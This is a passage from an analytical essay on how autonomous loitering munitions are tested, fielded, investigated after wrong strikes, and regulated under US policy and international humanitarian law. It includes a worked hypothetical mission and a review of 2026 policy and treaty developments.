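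If a drone hits with probability *h* on each attempt, its chance of passing, which requires at least two hits in three attempts, is 3*h*² − 2*h*³. A drone that hits half the time would pass half the time, and one that hits 70 per cent of the time would pass 78 per cent of the time. If a company's drone hit twice in two attempts, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below 78 per cent. The trial was too small to rank the six products that passed, but it could separate products that work from those that don't, which may have been enough for a ministry that needed to decide quickly.

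The trial also gives no estimate of the false-alarm rate. In its account, the ministry mentions no harmless vehicles in the scene and doesn't say how the software would have responded to them. This gap matters less than it would for an autonomous weapon, because the ministry says that a person still decides whether to strike. It would be serious if someone used the result to argue that the software could choose targets by itself.

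The ministry adds that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year. The software may have improved, or units may have used it ten times as often. The increase is evidence of wider use, but judging accuracy would require the number of attempts and the number of wrong strikes.

The United States has detailed rules for testing autonomous weapons, but few results are public. Under the 2023 directive, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, when they verify that testing was realistic. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for "urgent military need". The directive still requires testing after a waiver, but the waiver removes a point at which officials would have to examine the results.

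These rules are changing. Hindustan Times reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That month, a Senate committee approved a draft law that would write the existing review process into statute and set criteria for testing. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft relies on the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to make sure the weapons work in realistic conditions, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Neither the draft nor the cut was final at the time.

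On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up Project Agincourt, a programme to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. According to the National Law Review, it will try a buying process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, and the Army plans to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" and other systems by the 2028 fiscal year. A joint task force for autonomous warfare will handle operational testing as well as training and deployment. Its testers will work alongside users, so they will hear about faults sooner but also feel pressure to deploy.

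The project's leaders wrote on 19 October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems to expand and which to cut. MeriTalk reports that their letter gave no start date for operational testing. Competitions usually reward hits, so a munition with a low threshold for attacking will outscore one with a higher threshold unless the organisers also put harmless vehicles on the range and subtract points for attacking them.

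Another Hegseth memo, signed on 28 September, covers counter-drone weapons rather than loitering munitions, but it shows the direction of policy. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that approvers must reuse test results from other parts of the government and are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk. The memo also says commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. Hegseth has since issued a corrected version (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

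Counting delay as a risk is reasonable, because soldiers can die while a useful weapon awaits approval. Reusing test results saves time and may be just as safe if the new setting resembles the old one. For a camera-based munition, however, the same policy could mean using a false-alarm rate measured on a desert range for a wet European forest, where the true rate may differ.

### The case for learning from use

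Many developers would rather field a system early and improve it with battlefield data. Their argument is strong because no test range can reproduce everything a munition will meet. The Department of Defense calls exhaustive testing before deployment impossible and recommends continued monitoring, with recorded data and reports from users. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how Ukrainian developers use small models that run on cheap chips and can be retrained quickly as conditions change. Their data can come from their own battlefield operations, social media or the defence ministry's collection.

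Use can also reveal faults that developers missed. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes reported problems with the lock-on mode of Russia's Lancet-3 in late 2023 and early 2024. In footage published in January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Testers might never have thought to try the weapon with debris placed that way near a target.

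Learning from errors made in use endangers people near the target. The Lancet hit only debris, but a family might have been standing beside it.

Combat records are also less informative than they seem. A single-use munition destroys itself and often the evidence of what it hit, and without a data link it sends no data back. Ukrainian investigators recovered the computers from the munitions used in the Zaporizhzhia attack, so they may know more about how the software performed than the people who launched the munitions.

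If 2 per cent of strikes are wrong and an army can establish what it hit in only one case in four, there is a 61 per cent chance that after 100 strikes it will not have identified any wrong ones. It will know even less about how many harmless vehicles the munitions passed without attacking, and nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate without that number. If the errors have a shared cause, the army may record none until many munitions fail at once.

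Retraining on such records can make a classifier worse. If the army counts every burning vehicle as a success, the next version will learn from pictures of burnt farm lorries labelled as military vehicles. It will then give farm lorries higher scores as military targets.

An army can collect much of the same experience without letting the software attack. It can run the classifier in the background on reconnaissance drones and operator-designated munitions, where a person selects every target, and record what the software would have struck. A drone that passes 500 harmless vehicles a day provides 500 trials in real weather and terrain, although they are not fully independent. Analysts would still have to check the alerts and some of the vehicles the software ignored, and an operator's choice does not prove what an object was. The incident repository in the Senate draft, which would cover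 near misses as well as failures, could store these records.

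## Planning strikes around expected errors

Even a well-tested munition will sometimes select the wrong object. Planners can't predict which object, but they can often arrange the mission so that there is little nearby to hit by mistake. Each precaution has a drawback, usually that it delays the strike, makes surprise less likely or lets some targets escape.

### Precautions and their costs

| Expected error | Precaution | Military cost |
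|---|---|---|
| The classifier takes a civilian vehicle for a target | A narrow target category | The munition ignores other enemy vehicles |
| The munition passes many harmless vehicles | A small search area and a short flight | Targets that have moved away escape |
| The label is right, but civilians or friendly troops are there | A check just before launch | The launch waits, and a reconnaissance drone has to be free |
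| Many munitions make the same error | A cap on the number in the air, and staggered launches | The enemy has time to scatter |
| The tracker switches vehicles, or the supervisor loses contact | Abort whenever the munition loses its lock or link | Smoke and jamming waste munitions |
| The target's status depends on context | Human approval | The munition needs a working link and an operator's attention |
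| A fault nobody foresaw | A halt after any unexplained strike | The army loses the munition until it has an answer |

A narrow category helps only if it excludes the objects that the classifier confuses with targets. Narrowing the category from "military vehicle" to "howitzer" prevents most strikes on old army lorries, but a farm machine with a long pipe may still get a high score as a howitzer. The planner has to compare the list of confusions found in testing with what people in the area own.

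Under US policy, a narrow enough order can change how officials classify the weapon. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a "specific target group", but not a model of tank. If an operator selects one formation, and the crew's procedures make it likely that a homing munition will find only that formation, the munition counts as semi-autonomous. If it also has no autonomous mode, it doesn't need the senior approval that most autonomous weapons need.

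A check for civilians and friendly forces starts to go out of date at once. How far it has to reach depends on what could arrive before the munition finishes:

distance to check = speed of the arrival × (age of the check + time the munition stays active)

If the check is five minutes old and the munition will be active for 25 minutes, a person walking at 5 kilometres an hour could arrive from 2.5 kilometres away, and a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could arrive from 30 kilometres away. No army can check every car within 30 kilometres, so somebody has to close or watch the roads into the area until the munition is down.

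Staggered launches let operators check what one munition hit before they send the next. But if each strike and inspection takes ten minutes, 12 munitions sent one at a time take two hours, and mobile guns can drive off long before that. In unfamiliar conditions, a reasonable compromise is to start with one or two and send larger groups once those strikes have gone as intended.

In a war with heavy jamming, aborting on a lost link wastes the most munitions of any of these rules. If jamming cuts the link on 60 per cent of flights, the rule wastes 60 per cent of the munitions and gives the enemy a further reason to jam. Aborting on a lost lock wastes fewer, but the munition will abandon some correct targets that only passed behind trees. An aborted munition still carries its warhead, so the planner also has to choose an empty place for it to come down. The US directive requires a weapon that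 can't finish an attack within the intended time and area to end it or ask the operator, but it has no separate rule for a lost link.

Human approval is worth requiring where someone knows more than the camera shows, such as who owns a lorry. If the link is too poor for approval, these targets have to be removed from the target list.

A halt after one unexplained strike may look like an overreaction. The case for it is that the other munitions may share the cause. Suppose tests suggest that one strike in 1,000 will be wrong, but the planner sees a 5 per cent chance of an undetected fault that makes one in ten wrong in this terrain. If the first strike there is wrong, the chance that the fault exists becomes

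(0.05 × 0.1) ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001) = 0.84

If people had already confirmed 50 correct strikes in the same terrain, the chance that the next strike after a wrong one would also be wrong would be only about 3 per cent. The rule should therefore be strictest where the munition is new.

Halting also gives an opponent a reason to cause incidents. Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned in a letter about the US directive that adversaries might trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. An army can limit this danger by deciding beforehand who may lift a halt and on what evidence. The directive requires the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but it has no rule for when to stop using other weapons with the same software.

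### A mission in a farming valley

Suppose four enemy self-propelled howitzers are shelling a town from somewhere in a farming valley. The brigade defending the town has 12 loitering munitions that can select targets by camera. In tests on similar farmland, their classifier found 70 per cent of howitzers and flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless vehicles.

The first plan is to launch all 12 munitions at once and let them search the whole valley for "military vehicles" for two hours. The valley contains about 600 harmless vehicles. A munition that passed all of them without finding a real target would have a 45 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, if its errors were independent.

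The planner changes the target category to howitzers, so the munitions will no longer attack the battery's supply lorries and command vehicle. The brigade's own howitzers, nine kilometres to the south, are the same model as the enemy's, so only the limit on the search area can keep the munitions away from them.

Radar has traced the last shells to a wood and the fields around it, a rectangle of three by four kilometres with about 40 other vehicles. The munition's navigation can be wrong by up to 500 metres under jamming, so the planner keeps the search that far inside every edge. This leaves two by three kilometres, half the original rectangle. The munitions will miss any howitzer in the margin. Even if a munition strays over all 40 vehicles, its chance of a false alarm is now about 4 per cent. The planner allows ten minutes for the flight and 15 for the search, because the guns tend to move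 soon after firing.

A reconnaissance drone then finds eight people bringing in a harvest at a farm in the north-east corner of the search area. The planner removes that corner from the search area and requires human approval for any target within 500 metres of it. The drone stays to watch the two tracks that lead into the fields. If a car turns in, the supervisor will call off the munitions. This works only while the link holds, so the commander has the munitions set to abort if they lose it.

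Headquarters reports no friendly troops in the wood. The planner also calls the neighbouring battalion, which has a patrol walking back through the wood. The planner delays the launch 20 minutes to let the patrol get clear, and one howitzer drives away in that time.

The brigade launches two munitions. One loses its link and comes down in the field chosen for aborted flights, and the other hits a howitzer, as the drone's video confirms. Of the next two, one hits a second howitzer and the other dives on an irrigation machine, a long pipe on wheels, in an empty field. Nobody is hurt, but the cause is unknown. The commander halts the remaining eight munitions, and the fourth howitzer escapes.

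The first plan might have destroyed all four guns, but it might also have sent munitions over the farm, the patrol and every irrigation machine in the valley.

The next morning, the two surviving howitzers open fire from the edge of a village, among fields with dozens of irrigation machines. The brigade still has eight munitions but decides not to use them. Any search area that contained the guns would also contain houses, and the drone can't see who is inside. The link failed on one of the four flights the day before. Above all, the munitions would be searching among irrigation machines, which one of them had just mistaken for a target.

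If the commander doesn't launch, the guns fire for two more hours before a forward observer sees them leave the village and the brigade's artillery can attack them on an open road. People in the town may die in that time, and the commander has to weigh that risk against the danger to the villagers. A munition whose operator designates the target might have shortened the wait, but the houses and the unreliable link would have been problems for it too.

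### Investigating a wrong strike

A classifier's mistake is easier to investigate than a crew's, because investigators can run the saved image through the same version of the software and get the same score. They can then change one thing at a time. If an irrigation machine scores 0.91 as a howitzer, but 0.30 once its pipe is edited out of the image, the pipe probably caused the error. After the Kabul strike, by contrast, investigators had to ask 29 people what they remembered thinking.

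This works only if the records exist. Most of them can stay on the ground.

| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Software version, target category, threshold and priorities | Which other munitions may have the same fault |
| Limits on area and time, and who set them | Whether the munition stayed within its orders |
| Images and reports from the check before launch, with times | Whether the object was there, and whether anyone saw it |
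| Image and scores of the object selected | Whether the classifier mislabelled it |
| Log of the tracking and the link | Whether the munition struck the object it had selected, and whether anyone could have stopped it |
| Video of the strike from another drone, and the weather | What the munition hit, and in what conditions |
| Vehicles passed and left alone | How often the error happens |

The image and scores are the hardest to save because the strike destroys the munition's computer. The munition can transmit them just before impact, although the transmission may reveal its location. Aborting when the link fails therefore has a second benefit, since any munition that goes on to strike should have been able to send its last image. Encrypting the data stored on board makes it harder for the enemy to study a munition that fails to explode.

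In the valley, the records show that the current version of the software scores wheeled irrigation machines above the threshold. The brigade holds only a small share of the munitions with this fault, so every unit with that version needs the finding the same day, including units in other services and in allied armies that bought the munition.

The notice should identify the software version as well as the munition's name, because two crates of the same model may contain different versions. It also has to include an instruction that units can follow until an update exists, such as not searching irrigated farmland. A unit that hasn't confirmed receipt shouldn't launch. After engineers correct the classifier and testers check the new version, somebody still has to install it on stored munitions and record which ones have it.

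Sending the notice to many units makes a leak more likely, and an enemy who reads it learns what to use as a decoy. An army could send most units only the instruction and give the explanation only to the engineers. But soldiers who don't know the reason for an instruction will find it harder to recognise similar cases, such as a lorry carrying drainpipes.

The US directive requires some of what this planning needs. Before fielding a weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that someone will monitor it for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could cause failures. Tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

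Practice may lag behind. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned ten officials about ten military AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Ten is a small sample from more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. But the office that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

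A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use when AI helps to write or test code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The records are meant to let others trace a fault. The rule covers programming tools, not target recognition, but a munition's version record could contain the same three entries, which would let an army find every munition with a faulty classifier.

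The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would be well suited to keep such a register, since it is meant to bring the US military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives 1 October 2027 as the target date for its initial operations. The mission statement Vincent quotes covers speed, scale and cost, but doesn't mention learning from wrong strikes.

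### Weapon review and precautions in attack

Long before a mission, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state doesn't have to publish the result. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its directive on autonomous weapons requires legal reviews when the military buys or modifies one.

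A review can set conditions on a munition's use, though it can't settle whether a particular strike will be lawful. Reviewers might accept a camera-guided munition against howitzers in open country but reject it for towns. To make that distinction, they need error rates for each kind of terrain, so a review based on a single average rate gives a planner little guidance.

Frequent software updates make it unclear how long a review remains valid. Under the US directive, an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. The directive doesn't specify how large a difference must be. If small changes count, senior officials would have to review every weekly update, but if they don't, a series of them could produce a very different weapon without a new review.

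Reviewers also need to know what counts as a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets is a weapon system in its own right, even if it runs far from the munition. Otherwise, a review might cover a drone that flies accurately to any coordinates it receives, but not the program that chooses the coordinates.

Legal reviews are also under time pressure. According to ExecutiveGov, Hegseth's September memo on counter-drone weapons says lawyers should complete reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. That may be enough for a familiar weapon with good test data, but a similar limit would be short for a new classifier if the lawyers had to ask for missing tests.

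Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify targets, and to choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Where circumstances permit, they must also warn civilians whom the attack may affect. The article's proportionality rule bans attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive.

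These duties are easiest to apply when the planner knows the target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The planner in the valley couldn't verify the particular howitzer a munition would find, but could still ask whether everything the munition was likely to select in the area was a military objective. Once the brigade knows that its munitions attack irrigation machines, it can no longer claim to have verified its targets in a field full of those machines.

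Proportionality is harder to judge, because the harm depends on where the target is. The ICRC's view is that commanders must judge every possible strike in advance, so the planner would have to consider the worst place in the area where a howitzer might be. If that place is beside an occupied house, the planner would have to exclude it from the area. But the article refers to expected harm, which allows a looser reading: the planner could weight each possible strike by its probability. A 1 per cent chance of killing ten people would then count as 0.1 expected deaths, and a commander could accept it for a modest advantage. The ICRC's reading protects the people in that house better, but it would rule out some missions that carry very little risk.

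The duty to cancel an attack under Article 57 assumes that somebody can learn new facts and act on them, which nobody can do once the link to the munition fails. It would be odd if a commander could escape that duty by choosing a weapon that can't be recalled, and Article 57 also covers the choice of weapon. A commander with a recallable munition available therefore needs a reason to send one that can't be recalled.

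How much checking an attacker owes depends on what is "feasible", which many states understand as what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. Watching the two tracks was feasible for a brigade with a reconnaissance drone. A platoon under fire and without a drone would owe less checking, but it would also have less basis for using a weapon that chooses its own targets.

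### The Red Cross proposals and the case for existing law

The ICRC wants states to turn several of these precautions into binding rules. Anews reports that in November 2026 the ICRC called for a treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restrict the development and use of all others. The restrictions it suggested in proposals first published in 2021 include limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, limiting the area, duration and scale of use, keeping the weapons away from civilians, and ensuring that a person can supervise them and step in.

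The first mission in the valley would meet most of these conditions. Howitzers are military by nature, and the munitions searched six square kilometres for 15 minutes under supervision. Whether the mission kept away from civilians is debatable, because eight people were at a farm just outside the search area. An attack on "army lorries" would fail the first condition even if every lorry belonged to the enemy's army that day.

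Opponents of a new treaty argue that existing law is enough because it already prohibits indiscriminate attacks and requires weapon reviews and precautions. Fixed limits might also prohibit the safer choice. Two hours over an empty desert can be less dangerous than ten minutes over a town, and a munition that waits for a clear view may do less harm than an artillery barrage. Opponents also worry that the states most likely to misuse these weapons would not join.

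The weakness of this position is that existing law gives planners very few standards for judging their own precautions. One commander could set a search area of six square kilometres and another 600, and both could say that their precautions were feasible. Planners also can't work out a time limit from the standards used by states and NATO. The Cove, an Australian Army publication, lists "appropriate human oversight" in Britain, "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO and the "meaningful human control" that 42 states endorsed in September 2025. The US directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment".

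The ICRC's restrictions don't contain numbers either, so a treaty based on them might leave commanders much of the same judgement. It would make the biggest difference where it prohibits something outright, as with weapons that target people. A commander may now argue that a particular use against soldiers would be lawful, but the ICRC's rule would prohibit all such uses.

### US policy since the June 2026 memorandum

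The most recent public text of Directive 3000.09 dates from 25 January 2023. It permits autonomous weapons and exempts some from senior approval, such as supervised systems that defend a base against incoming missiles.

On 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Under the memorandum, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also ensure that AI systems are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This definition could support rules on recording strikes and halting use.

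The update was still pending when Tan wrote about it on 24 July, and no revised text appeared to be public by early December. The Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as sharing little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

The US military approved new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The document envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says future war may require fully autonomous systems. It also adds material on reducing civilian harm. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that a person is always involved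 in critical decisions.

In his letter, Gallego asked how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire, and doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks to US troops. He also warned that the United States could lose access to bases or airspace abroad after an incident. Congress may settle some of these questions itself. Liang describes a House version of the legislation, shorter than the Senate committee's draft law, that would instruct the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues. She calls the legislation's path through Congress uncertain.

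### The Geneva decision of 21 November 2026

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts agreed on elements for an instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked the treaty's review conference in November to allow one year to negotiate a new protocol.

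The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a weaker decision. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. According to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, most countries wanted a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead.

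Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and told reporters that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity, noting that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

States decide by consensus under the convention, so one determined opponent can block binding rules there. The 163 states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere and adopt it by vote, but it would bind only those that joined.
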